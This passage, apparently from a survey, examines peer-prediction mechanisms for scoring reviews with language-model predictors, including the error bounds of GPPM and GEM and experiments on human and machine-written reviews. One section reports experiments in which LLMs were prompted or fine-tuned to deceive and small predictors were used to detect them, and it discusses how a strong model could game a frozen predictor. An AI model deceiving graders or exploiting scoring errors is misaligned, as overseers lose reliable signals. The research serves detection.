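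Gao and colleagues prove a general version. If the lazy equilibrium pays everyone more than the honest one when there are no checks and reading is free, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed. They show that, under natural assumptions, this condition holds for every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of that works without a known prior. Redesigning the peer scoring doesn't help. Of any two signals students could share, one pays at least as well as the other, and the instructor can't tell from the reports which one is quality, so there will always be situations where the lazy signal pays better.

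How much this matters depends on what the editor wants. In the example, peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium without any checks, since a student who reports the length while everyone else reads earns nothing. Gao and colleagues also require that the whole group not prefer another equilibrium. They treat rewards as free, as grades or badges are, and count only the checks.

Their theorems don't strictly cover GPPM, because its language model has learned a lot about how people write reviews. But GPPM still rewards low-effort signals, as it did for the skimmer whose review named only the paper's general topic.

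### Paying only for what the cheap signal leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, propose a way around this problem. They observe that experts usually know what non-experts will say. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa also knows that most people will guess Florida, so she may do better under ordinary peer prediction by answering Florida. Their mechanism lets her report both answers and pays for each level of information separately, counting only what it adds to the levels below it.

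In their main example, ten evaluators judge an essay's length, writing and quality. Judging only the length takes each of them 1 unit of effort. Two of them need 2 units to judge length and writing, and 5 to judge all three. The other eight need 4 and 10. Evaluators always agree about length and usually about writing, but they judge quality correctly only 70% of the time, and well-written essays are usually good. So judging quality as well as length and writing raises an evaluator's information about a peer's full report from 0.9190 to 0.9305 nats.

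Paying for total information would be very expensive. The extra 3 units of effort add 0.0115 nats, so the editor would have to pay about 261 per nat to cover them. Each careful evaluator would collect 243, and the other eight, who would judge only the writing, would collect 240 each.

Kong and Schoenebeck instead set a price for information about the peer's quality judgment, given the peer's judgments of length and writing. A careful evaluator has 0.0115 nats of this information, and one who stops at the writing has 0.0041. With a price of about 424 per nat for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length, the two low-cost evaluators earn 5 each, just enough to cover their effort. The others can't earn enough to cover theirs, so they don't take part, and the total payment is about 10.

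This saving makes the payments noisier. If the editor pays the pointwise mutual information for each essay, the quality payment has a standard deviation of about 64 around an average of 5. Evaluators would need to judge hundreds of essays before their pay reliably reflected their work.

Lu and colleagues adapt the idea in GSPPM by putting information that takes little effort to get into the predictor's prompt, so reviewers don't have to report it. Either way, the editor has to know what that information is. If reviewers can guess who wrote a paper and the synopsis leaves out the authors' names, shared regard for a famous author will still raise their scores. A spot check doesn't have this problem, since it compares the review with what a careful reader found.

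### What the editor has to supply

| Method | What it costs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A rubric and a model call per review | Nothing about honesty |
| ElicitationGPT | A trusted review of every item, and several similar items | Reporting what you know is best, if the model reads correctly and you either know or don't |
| Spot checks with fixed pay | Trusted reviews of a random share of items | Careful reading is best whatever others do, if the share is large enough |
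| Peer prediction given cheap signals | A second review, and the cheap signals themselves | Honesty is an equilibrium, up to the predictor's error |

Gao and colleagues think that an organizer can almost always get trusted reports, if only by hiring an expert to visit a few restaurants. Kong and Schoenebeck reply that checks are expensive, and impossible where opinions legitimately differ, as people's experiences of a restaurant do. Trusted answers are easiest to get in teaching. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) describes mixing in submissions whose true grade the instructor already knows, and sending instructors the items that students disagree about most. A conference can ask a senior researcher to reread a sample of papers and check whether a proof holds, but it has a harder time finding anyone whose opinion of a paper's importance counts as the truth.

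Trusted reports can also support peer scoring. For example, a reviewer whose reports have matched the trusted answers can become a reference for others. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes Goel and Faltings's Deep Bayesian Trust Mechanism, which uses peer reports to reduce the number of checks. Gao and colleagues' 2016 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only designs that check each report with a fixed probability and score the rest with a peer-prediction rule that ignores the checks.

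## How accurate the predicting model has to be

An editor with no trusted answers to check reviews against depends on the predictor, and the guarantees for scoring written reviews all allow for its errors. GPPM allows an error of up to ε, the most by which a forecast based on an honest, careful review can fall short of the true probabilities. A fixed same-source test has a similar limit, which Robertson calls critic regret.

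### The most a manipulation can gain

Critic regret is r = V − u, where V is the best average score that any labelling rule could reach on a set of reports and u is the average score that the editor's own critic reaches on the same reports. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect critic.

Suppose the critic is perfect for honest reports and a reviewer then changes how she reports. Robertson splits her loss into two parts:

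u(honest) − u(changed) = [V(honest) − V(changed)] + r(changed).

The bracket is the information the reviewer destroyed. By the data processing inequality, it can't be negative if she based her reports only on her own signal. The last term is the critic's regret on the new reports. In the earlier example of a reviewer who reversed all her verdicts, the payoff fell from 1.25 to 0.75. Reversed verdicts carry as much information as honest ones, so the bracket is zero and the whole loss of 0.5 is regret.

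Real critics are not perfect for honest reports. The same definitions then give

gain from the change = r(honest) − r(changed) − [V(honest) − V(changed)].

The last two terms can only reduce the gain, so the gain is at most r(honest), the critic's regret on honest reports. Suppose the best possible rule would score a reviewer's honest reviews at 0.95 and the editor's critic scores them at 0.70, a regret of 0.25. If the reviewer moves her most specific remark to the first line of every review, the critic may detect the matches more easily and score her at 0.90. She then gains 0.20 without telling the editor anything new, and no trick based on her own signal can gain her more than 0.25.

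GPPM's guarantee has the same form, with ε as the bound on the predictor's regret. Both guarantees limit the gain only for a reviewer who relies on her own signal. A reviewer who has seen the peer's review, or knows the peer's habits, can gain more.

Scores on the same-source test cannot exceed one, which also limits the gain from manipulation, however bad the critic is. The human reviews of ICLR papers averaged 0.818, so manipulation could have raised that average by at most 0.182. A log score has no comparably useful ceiling. If the peer's review has a log probability of −340, the score could in principle rise by 340 nats.

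Choosing the critic again after seeing the reports would remove the regret, so moving remarks around would no longer bring a gain. But it would also leave reversed verdicts unpunished.

A critic can have zero regret without distinguishing every possible review. In Robertson's method of rerunning one model, the critic sorts reviews into labels, and its regret equals the information about the paper that the labels leave out. Suppose each review consists of a correct verdict, with two equally likely values, and a coin flip. A critic that labels reviews by verdict and ignores the coin has zero regret, although it sorts four possible reviews into only two groups. A critic that gives every review the same label has a regret of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

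### How large the error is likely to be

An error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over a peer report of 300 tokens. On ICLR papers, human reviews scored higher than machine-written ones under GPPM, by an average of 2.9 (GPT-4) and 10.0 (GPT-3.5). Lu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms, but the figures are probably in nats, because software for running language models normally reports natural logarithms. If they were in bits, the gaps would be only 2.0 and 6.9 nats. Rewriting the reviews as short lists of judgments reduces the error, but 150 tokens at the same rate would still add up to 7.5 nats.

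Nobody can measure ε directly, because nobody knows the true distribution of reviews. The published GEM scores do show that errors of this size occur. For the same GPT-4o reviews, Xu and colleagues got averages of 48.0 and 20.1 with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama predictors. The true mutual information is the same in both averages, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the predictors' errors:

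Including the review reduced the small model's error by 27.9 more than it reduced the large model's error.

Since errors can't be negative, the small model's error without the review and the large model's error with it must add up to at least 27.9 nats, apart from sampling noise. At least one of them is therefore about 14 nats or more.

The effect of an error this size on the payments depends on the cost of effort. Suppose a careful reading costs 1 and a skim costs 0.2, and that a careful reading gives 4 nats more information about the peer's report than a skim and 10 nats more than no reading. Under GPPM's payment formula, the scale is the larger of 0.8/4 and 1/10, which is 0.2 per nat. With ε at 5 nats, a reviewer might gain up to 0.2 × 5 = 1, the full cost of a careful reading, by departing from honest, careful work. With ε at 15 nats, she might gain up to 3.

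The editor can pay more per nat, which helps as long as ε is below the 4 nats that separate a careful reading from a skim. The table shows the payment per nat at which careful, honest work is certain to pay at least as well as skimming, and what a careful reader might still gain by misreporting at that rate.

| Predictor's error | Pay per nat | Most a careful reader could gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|
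| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 nat | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 nats | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 nats | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 4 nats or more | No scale is enough | |

Higher pay makes it worthwhile for reviewers to read the paper, but it also increases what they can gain by exploiting the predictor's errors. When the predictor's error is 3 nats, the possible gain from misreporting is more than twice the cost of reading the paper.

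### Why the score can work when the bound is empty

With 15 nats of error and gaps of a few nats, GPPM's theorem guarantees nothing about effort. Human reviews still scored higher on average, because the theorem has to assume that every bit of the error counts against the careful reviewer. Her actual lead over a skimmer is

extra information − error when forecasting from the careful review + error when forecasting from the skim.

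Suppose a careful review carries 4 nats more information than a skim, and the predictor's error is 15 nats when it forecasts from the careful review. If its error is also 15 nats when it forecasts from the skim, the errors cancel and the careful reviewer scores 4 nats higher. If the error on the skim is 12 nats, the careful reviewer's lead falls to 1, and if it is 9, the skimmer wins by 2. The theorem has to cover the case where the predictor makes no error on the skim, in which case the skimmer would win by 11.

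The errors will often be similar, because the predictor forecasts the same peer report in both cases. If it mispredicts how long peers' reviews are or how they word their complaints, it does so whichever review is in the prompt. This probably also explains why the small Llama model could inflate all the GEM scores without changing their order much.

The predictor's errors probably cancel when reviewers write naturally, without thinking about the predictor. A reviewer who does think about it can look for wording that shrinks the error on her own text, and then the errors no longer cancel. So a positive gap between ordinary reviews is good evidence that the score is informative, but only weak evidence that it would stay informative once reviewers were paid according to it.

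### Changing the size of the predictor

Xu and colleagues compared the two Llama predictors on reviews of the same papers by 20 language models. The rank correlation between the predictors' average scores was 0.93 for GEM, 0.92 for GEM-S given the abstract, and 0.90 for GEM-S given the abstract and the strengths and weaknesses stated by the reviewed paper's authors. The smaller model runs on a single modest graphics processor.

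Both predictors put Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet in the top two under GEM and the same three models at the bottom. They differed more in the middle, where GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 9th with the large predictor and 14th with the small one, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked 15th and 10th. An editor could therefore use the small predictor to separate strong reviewers from weak ones, but it is less reliable for ordering those in between. The averages cover 300 papers, so the correlations don't show that the predictors would agree about a single review.

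Both predictors also come from one family and probably share many errors. Their agreement shows that size matters little within that family, but it would mean less if both were wrong in the same way.

The model that rewrites the reviews before scoring may matter more than the predicting model. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for this step, the three rank correlations with the original results were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.83. The correlation between GEM scores and an instructor's grades for student reviews fell from 0.43 to 0.27, and the scores became easier to inflate.

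Lu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. Their Judgment method, in which the model rates how strongly one review supports another's claims, worked less well with Llama 2 than with GPT-4. Wu and Hartline's correlations also fell sharply when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4. Summarizing a review, or deciding whether it supports a claim, seems to need a much stronger model than supplying token probabilities for a cleaned-up list of judgments does.

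### A predictor with 135 million parameters

Qiu and colleagues used the smallest predictor, SmolLM-135M, in their main training experiment. It helped to score answers from models about 60 times its size.

The researchers assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing tests, including MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and reading-comprehension sets for schoolchildren. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy at the end.

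Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. SmolLM-135M was the only predictor. The researchers separately fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on the 120,000 scored pairs then restored most of the lost accuracy.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built the pairs from the grades of a model judge, which scored each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter predictor restored more accuracy than a judge of the same size or Mistral 7B, a judge about 50 times larger. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been taught to deceive.

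Three of the four answers to each question came from honest copies, so scoring mainly required identifying the one that differed. This makes the result less surprising, though a judge 50 times larger did worse on the same task.

### Smaller predictors and better detection

Qiu and colleagues then varied the sizes of the predictors and the participants. The predictors ranged from SmolLM-135M to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the participants were Llama 3.1 8B and the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In each test, the honest and deceptive participants were copies of one model with different prompts. The researchers measured how well a participant's score predicted whether it was honest.

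Peer prediction scores predicted honesty better as the participants became larger relative to the predictor, a pattern the paper calls inverse scaling. The method still worked when participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and adding participants also improved it. Model judges got worse as the size gap grew, and they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

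Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the predictor to a juror who hears an informant before guessing what a defendant will say. A juror as clever as the defendant can work out the answer alone, so the informant hardly matters. A weaker juror depends on the informant, so an honest informant makes the guess much better and a dishonest one makes it much worse.

The formula for the lead supports this too. Part of a liar's penalty comes from the predictor's own error, as it did when a bluff scored below a blank report because the editor's forecast moved too far. A confident false answer probably misleads a small model, while a larger one may recognize it as false and barely change its forecast. A predictor good enough to infer what the liar really believes would forecast as well from the lie as from the truth, so the liar would lose nothing, as in the cases of the reversed verdicts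 and the newly chosen critic. GPPM's theorem limits what a lie can gain, and a more accurate predictor tightens that limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a more accurate predictor will penalize lies more.

Factors other than size also matter. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

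| Predictor | Qwen2.5 7B answering | Qwen2.5 0.5B answering | Average over six answering models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 58% | 62% |

The largest Qwen model has the best average and does well even when it is 14 times larger than the models it scores. The 3-billion-parameter version is the worst, and its size doesn't obviously explain why. Two models with 7 billion parameters differ by 12 points on average. An editor who picked a predictor by size alone would often choose badly, whether they favored larger or smaller models.

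The scores are also noisy. Even the best combination overall, at 81%, gave the lie the higher score on about one question in five.

### Honest answers and correct ones

It is easier to detect a model instructed to deceive than an honest mistake. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly answers' scores correlated with their correctness, with participants ranging from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 8B.

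| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest predictors, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. This may be because three of the four participants were Qwen models, which probably make similar mistakes. Llama, the largest participant, would then be the hardest to predict from the others' answers, and a stronger predictor might detect the similarity among the Qwen models more easily.

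Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can explain only part of the shortfall. If half the answers were correct and the scores followed a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would still reach about 0.8. Peer prediction reached 0.19 at best, while the strongest judge reached 0.24. An editor who has a judge of about the participants' size would do better to use it than peer prediction for this purpose.

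The results look better when averaged over whole subjects. The correlation between a subject's mean score and mean accuracy was 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The predictor seems to work best where answers contain a chain of reasoning, which gives it more information than a bare fact does. Reviews of research contain both reasoning and bare facts.

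### Using several predictors

Qiu and colleagues also combined predictors, and larger groups tended to beat their best single member at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. They weighted each predictor by its parameter count raised to a negative power. A power of −1 worked best, giving SmolLM-135M about 52 times the weight of a 7-billion-parameter model. With other powers, adding predictors sometimes made the results worse.

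The two ways to combine predictors affect the limit on manipulation differently. The experiment added up weighted log probabilities, which makes the group's error the weighted average of its members' errors. This method can average out noise but can't push the limit below that of the best member.

The paper's theorem on large pools covers the variant that averages the predictors' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Because the average of m probabilities is at least 1/m times the largest of them, the group's error is at most ln m above the best member's. If three predictors have errors of 9, 15 and 20 nats, averaging their logarithms gives an error of 14.7 nats, while averaging their probabilities gives at most 9 + ln 3 ≈ 10.1 nats. With three predictors, an editor can therefore come within about one nat of the best one's error without knowing which is best.

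### Deception that nobody aimed at the predictor

Most of the deceptive answers in these experiments came from prompting a model for false but extremely convincing answers, then using a second prompt to remove any caveats that revealed the falsehood. The models had no information about the scoring and no chance to learn which answers score well. The manipulator in the theorem would instead search for any text that exploits the predictor's error.

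Qiu and colleagues ran three checks that narrow the gap. In one, the participants came from three model families, with an honest and a deceptive version of each. Honest answers were therefore not in the majority, and they did not all come from copies of one model. The advantage of small predictors remained.

The pattern also held in a check with MisleadLM, a 2024 question-answering model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Its deception is more realistic than prompted deception, but it learned to deceive human raters, and text that fools a person may not affect a small model's token probabilities.

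The remaining check varied how many of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B lied. With Mistral 7B as predictor, honest copies outscored liars when one copy lied, but liars scored higher when two or three did. With SmolLM-360M, honest copies still scored higher when two lied, and the results were mixed when three did. Any liar would still have scored higher on average by switching to honesty if the others had not changed.

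The paper presents the training result as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimization. Training pushed the model towards higher scores, but the predictor had scored all the pairs before training. Querying a 135-million-parameter predictor takes very little compute, so a strong model that could see its scores during training could test thousands of phrasings for each answer.

One result suggests that the gains, though limited, were real. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had not scored the training pairs, gave higher scores to models trained with peer prediction and lower scores to one trained to deceive. A harder test, based on critic regret, would train a model for many rounds against a frozen predictor, then score the results with a stronger predictor not used in training. If scores rise only under the frozen predictor, the gains came from critic regret.

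Qiu and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026, and no one seems to have replicated it independently yet. The models they used as participants date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they would be better at finding a small predictor's weaknesses. The inverse scaling was measured on lies that models were prompted to tell, so it can't show whether a small predictor would still work against these stronger models.

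Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by trying several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This is good advice, since the results varied erratically from model to model, but it means that the editor needs some trusted answers after all. A conference could use a sample of reviews that senior researchers have checked, though the predictor that does best on those may not do best on the rest.

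## Whether predicting a peer means writing a good review

Even with a perfect predictor, an editor would learn only how well one review predicts another. Researchers have checked whether that correlates with review quality by deliberately damaging reviews, replacing human reviews with machine-written ones, and comparing the prediction scores with a teacher's grades.

### Damaging reviews on purpose

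Lu and colleagues tested GPPM in 2024 on two sets of reviews. One had 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020, when reviewers rarely used language models. The other had about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. In each trial, they drew two reviews of the same paper or restaurant and scored one against the other. They then damaged the scored review and scored it again.

They damaged reviews by swapping in a review of a different item, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgment from the rewritten list. The probabilities came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

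The table shows the average number of points a review lost when damaged under Token-Preprocess, the version that rewrites reviews before scoring, and the chance that the intact review should beat the damaged one in a single trial. The score changes roughly follow a bell curve, so this chance depends only on the average change divided by its standard deviation. For example, replacing an ICLR review with a review of another paper lowered the score by 20.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5. The average loss is about one standard deviation above zero, so the intact review should score higher about 84% of the time.

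| Damage | ICLR: points lost | ICLR: intact review wins | Yelp: points lost | Yelp: intact review wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of another item | 20.8 | 84% | 5.0 | 68% |
| Every other sentence deleted | 5.1 | 63% | 0.5 | 53% |
| Every other judgment deleted | 8.9 | 80% | 0.4 | 53% |

Every kind of damage lowered the average score, but on Yelp, the scores distinguished full reviews from those with half their text deleted barely better than chance. Lu and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied. With Judgment, the version for closed models, the drop from deleting sentences in Yelp reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although the paper's summary reports a significant drop after every kind of damage.

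Xu and colleagues later got clearer results from Yelp with GEM, using only reviews of at least 1,000 characters. Deleting every other sentence lowered the average score by 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as the 0.40 on ICLR reviews. Review length probably explains much of the weakness in the earlier Yelp results.

The experiment also supports the claim that text is easier to score than ratings. As a baseline, Lu and colleagues applied the log score to the reviewers' numerical ratings alone, with a prior estimated from past data. When they replaced a rating with one given to another paper, the average loss was a third of its standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation for text.

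These tests are quite easy. Lu and colleagues call them a sanity check that any useful mechanism should pass. A careless reviewer is more likely to submit a fluent, complete review written with little thought.

### Human reviews against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

To imitate this, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the full text of the ICLR papers and asked for reviews. They put these in place of human reviews and scored them against another human's review of the same paper. They assumed the human reviews were the best and GPT-3.5's the worst, so a good mechanism should rank human reviews first, GPT-4's second and GPT-3.5's last.

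| Mechanism | Human lead over GPT-4 | Human wins | Human lead over GPT-3.5 | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM, rewritten reviews | 2.9 | 56% | 10.0 | 70% |
| GSPPM, rewritten reviews | 5.4 | 64% | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPPM, raw reviews | −0.5 | 49% | 8.1 | 60% |
| GSPPM, raw reviews | 12.9 | 71% | 13.8 | 72% |

With rewritten reviews, both mechanisms gave the expected order on average. Putting the abstract in the prompt, as GSPPM does, nearly doubled the lead of human reviews over GPT-4 reviews and reduced the noise. This fits the idea that much of a machine review's score comes from information in the abstract.

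The last row has the largest human lead over GPT-4, but GSPPM on raw reviews hardly distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that language style affects the predictions, since the two models write alike and humans write differently from both. If so, a human review helps predict another human's review partly because both sound human. Rewriting removes some of this resemblance, but nobody knows how much of the leads of 2.9 and 5.4 comes from what remains.

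### What the noise means for a reviewer's pay

A lead of 5.4 points is enough to make honest work pay better on average. Suppose a careful review takes effort worth $10 and pasting in GPT-4's review takes none. Under GSPPM, the editor has to pay $1.87 per point for the careful review to earn $10 more on average. But the standard deviation of the difference is then about $27. The careful reviewer would have been paid more for GPT-4's review on 36% of papers, and at least $20 more on about one paper in seven. Under GPPM, with the same average difference of $10, the standard deviation is about $71.

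Averaging scores over more papers helps distinguish human reviewers from GPT-4, but slowly. A human reviewer would need to review about 20 papers under GSPPM, or 135 under GPPM, for her average to exceed GPT-4's 95% of the time. With five papers, her average would be higher 79% of the time under GSPPM and 62% under GPPM.

These figures compare two reviews of the same paper against the same peer, which is the right comparison for a reviewer deciding whether to do the work. An editor who wants to rank reviewers has a harder problem, because the reviewers read different papers and have different peers. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that a positive average difference is enough to create an incentive, but that using the scores to measure quality would require the worse review to score higher far less often.

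### When pay isn't proportional to the score

An award for the top tenth of reviewers can break the incentive for honesty, as can letter grades, threshold bonuses, or a cutoff score below which a conference stops inviting reviewers. Zhang and colleagues call a mechanism stochastically dominant truthful if, for every possible cutoff score, an honest reviewer is at least as likely to reach it as a dishonest one. Honesty is then the best policy for anyone who prefers higher scores, however they value the differences between scores.

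Correlated Agreement, the rule with a bonus question and a penalty question, doesn't have this property when it reuses questions. Suppose a reviewer from the running example, who is right 80% of the time, judges two papers. Each paper serves once as the bonus question and once as the penalty question, and the two scores are averaged. Honest reviewers average 0.18, but about 5% of the time they score −1, the lowest possible. Someone who always writes "good" always scores zero. A reviewer who would lose her place by scoring −1 is therefore safer writing "good" without reading the papers.

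An editor can repair any truthful mechanism with bounded scores by turning the score into a lottery. The highest possible score gives a 100% chance of a prize, the lowest gives 0%, and scores in between give proportional chances. A reviewer can then only win or lose, so she wants the highest chance of winning, which she gets by having the highest average score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk.

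The lottery would be very expensive for written reviews. Suppose all GSPPM scores fall within a range of 300 points. A careful review's 5.4-point lead over GPT-4 then raises the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. For that increase to be worth $10, the prize has to be about $560, and if a typical score is in the middle of the range, the editor pays an average of $280 per review. The log score also has no lower limit, so the editor has to set one, which weakens the guarantee of honesty for reviewers whose scores might fall below it.

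A lottery also discards information. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. If scores range over 300 points with an average in the middle and a standard deviation of 15, the lottery has a tenth of the sensitivity of the score itself. Splitting the items into K groups and running a separate lottery for each recovers part of the loss, making sensitivity √K times that of a single lottery.

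For yes-or-no answers, Zhang and colleagues found a better method, Enforced Agreement. The editor decides beforehand how many of a reviewer's answers will count as "good", say 10 out of 20. If she writes "good" 13 times, the editor changes three of those answers to "bad" at random and then counts how often her answers match a peer's. She gains nothing by overusing the popular answer, and they prove that honesty is stochastically dominant as long as the two reviewers' impressions are positively related. In their simulations with 50 workers, getting a given level of effort cost less with this method and a bonus for high scorers than with any truthful mechanism that pays in proportion to the score.

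The proof doesn't extend to three or more possible answers, and written reviews have far more. Zhang and colleagues also expect mechanisms with complicated scores, such as estimates of mutual information, to lack the property, because these give a dishonest reviewer more ways to reach one of the top scores. An editor using GPPM or GEM should therefore keep pay proportional to the score and avoid awards and cutoffs.

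### Agreement with an instructor's grades

The tests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 relied on assumptions about which reviews were better. Xu and colleagues instead compared scores with an instructor's grades. Students in a graduate machine learning course had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and the instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Xu and colleagues scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the predictor, and averaged the results.

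| Method | Rank correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GEM without rewriting | 0.30 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM-S, given an abstract | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.54 |

Each step that removes shortcuts improved the correlation, as the theory predicts. The judge's correlation was slightly higher than GEM-S's, but with this many reviews each correlation is uncertain by about 0.07, so the difference could easily be luck. One instructor in one course is also limited evidence.

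Review length may explain part of each of these correlations. Xu and colleagues also tested several older measures, including BARTScore-precision, which rose when they deleted half of a review's sentences and fell when they padded a review. Its correlation with the grades was −0.51, so the instructor probably tended to give longer reviews better grades. A word count might have matched the grades about as well as GEM did. Longer student reviews often do contain more useful points, but the correlations don't show that GEM can identify good points.

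Deleting every other sentence from ICLR reviews lowered the judge's scores by 1.29 standard deviations and GEM's by 0.40. When GPT-4o filled the gaps with plausible sentences, the drops were 0.42 and 0.31, so the judge's original drop came mostly from the visible gaps. Reviews written from the abstract alone lowered GEM by 0.19 and GEM-S by 0.57, while the judge rated them above the human originals. GEM-S therefore seems the best of the three at detecting a polished review by someone who hasn't read the paper.

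### Models that outscored human reviewers

Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench, which ranks language models by their reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. For each paper, they compared one human review with the models' reviews and used two other human reviews as peer reports.

Larger models generally outscored smaller ones from the same family. Qiu and colleagues' own score also rose with size across the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on questions in 85 domains. This is some evidence that the scores track quality, since larger models in one family usually reason better.

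Comparisons between model families are less reassuring. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025, scored 17.3 under GEM, below GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.3. R1 scored higher when the predictor also saw the abstract and the authors' stated strengths and weaknesses, but only by 1.9 to 1.4. GEM scores also had a correlation of 0.74 with HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a text, but only 0.37 with MATH, a set of competition math problems. Either reviewing draws little on mathematical ability or the score doesn't reward the criticisms that need it.

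Several large models outscored the average human reviewer under GEM and under GEM-S given the abstract. When the predictor was also given the authors' own list of strengths and weaknesses, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues think this is because strong models repeat the limitations that authors admit to, while people leave them out to save time. The prompt probably contributed too. It required at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with supporting detail, whereas a reviewer with one decisive objection would write much less.

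An editor can therefore make either the models or the humans score higher by choosing what to put in the synopsis. The version that subtracts the authors' own points is closest to what most editors want from a reviewer.

### Careful and careless reviews of the same paper

The experiments in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* come closest to the problem of paying for effort, because they compare careful reviews with careless and dishonest ones written by the same model. On average, the same-source test hardly separated them, and low-effort reviews scored only 0.007 below faithful ones. Robertson and Koyejo also measured each method's AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of faithful reviews scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic review. Random guessing gives 0.5.

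| Method | AUC on ICLR reviews |
|---|---|
| Same-source test | 0.54 |
| Mutual information from token probabilities, as in GEM | 0.48 |
| Model judge that sees the paper | 0.48 |
| GPPM | 0.42 |

On the nine translation and summary tasks, the same-source test had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.64 to 0.77, which leaves out peer review, where no method did much better than chance and GPPM did worse. Robertson and Koyejo attribute this to compression, since a review is about a twentieth of the length of the paper it covers and two careful reviewers may choose different things to write about.

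The test's design probably lowered these figures too. Four kinds of review counted as faithful, including the real human review. Half of the possible faithful pairs therefore include a human review, compared with a quarter of the mixed pairs. Because the human reviews resembled the others less, they would lower the faithful pairs' scores under any method that rewards resemblance.

The results look better when averaged over many pairs. The same-source test separated good-faith reviews from problematic ones by 1.8 standard deviations, GPPM by 0.7, and the judge that saw the paper by 0.3. Without the paper, the judge scored the problematic reviews higher by 1.7. But the good-faith group includes reviews that an editor would hardly call good, because the researchers told some of these reviewers to be pedantic, to be excessively harsh, or to demand unreasonable extensions. They counted these reviewers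 as good-faith because their reviews still convey what the paper contains.

When the judge could see the paper, it separated faithful reviews from low-effort ones much better than the same-source test did, with average scores of 0.70 and 0.54 compared with a gap of 0.007 on the test. However, it scored the human reviews lowest, at 0.44, below even the reviews with altered results. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the machine reviews, so the low human scores could reflect a bias toward its own style or a fair assessment of some hurried reviewers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

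### Human and machine reviews since 2024

These tests all depend on knowing which reviews are better. Lu and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 wrote worse reviews than experts, and said their work would be largely unnecessary if machine reviews surpassed careful human ones. The evidence was mixed even then. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 pilot study in which ten people gave GPT-4's reviews and human reviews the same average rating for helpfulness, although GPT-4's were more uneven.

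Newer systems compare well with the average human reviewer. *ReviewerToo* (2025) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The model correctly predicted whether a paper was accepted 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer, who had the advantage that their own reviews helped determine the decisions. A model judge rated the machine reviews above the human average but below the best experts. They were strong on checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker on judging whether a method was new or a theoretical contribution mattered.

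The AI conference AAAI published the results of a pilot with machine reviews in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system could run code and search the web, and it finished all the reviews within a day for less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, respondents preferred the machine reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, but authors and reviewers know the papers well enough for their views on accuracy to count.

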